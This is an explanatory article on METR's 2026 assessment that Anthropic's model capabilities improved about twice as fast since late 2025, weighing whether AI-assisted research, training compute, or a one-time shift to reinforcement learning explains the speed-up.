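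Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores and training compute data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that this was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", according to its report as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

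METR found that the pace of AI progress nearly doubled without compute doubling twice as often, so faster improvement in models does not necessarily mean that developers' spending on training is growing faster. The finding also conflicts with some forecasting models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that spending on compute also drives improvements in algorithms, and derive that progress must be proportional to growth in compute. Under their model, the pace of progress could double only if compute doubled twice as often, though they measure progress differently from METR.

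Before METR's study, a large training run looked like a more likely cause of the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos. In the spring of 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was probably not enough to explain the jump, which left room for an unusually large increase in training compute. METR, which had internal data that Todd did not, reached the opposite view about the cause of most of the later gains, although it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

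Another explanation also requires no acceleration in total compute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that each company sped up once. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's change could therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. If so, the companies may have moved money from one stage of training to another, a shift each can make only once.

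Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion about compute, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The public version of the report also gives no separate figures for individual stages of training. The result for benchmark scores depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across analysis choices and is 1.4 times when models from all developers are included.

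Anthropic's accounts are at least compatible with METR's finding. After a rough adjustment for higher prices in 2026, the company's total compute spending has grown at a steady rate of about fourfold a year since 2023.

However, METR's statement covers only one company's compute, so it doesn't rule out faster growth in dollar costs. B200 rental prices more than doubled during 2026. A developer that relied on short-term contracts could therefore have increased its training compute at the usual pace and still seen the cost of its largest run rise much faster than before.
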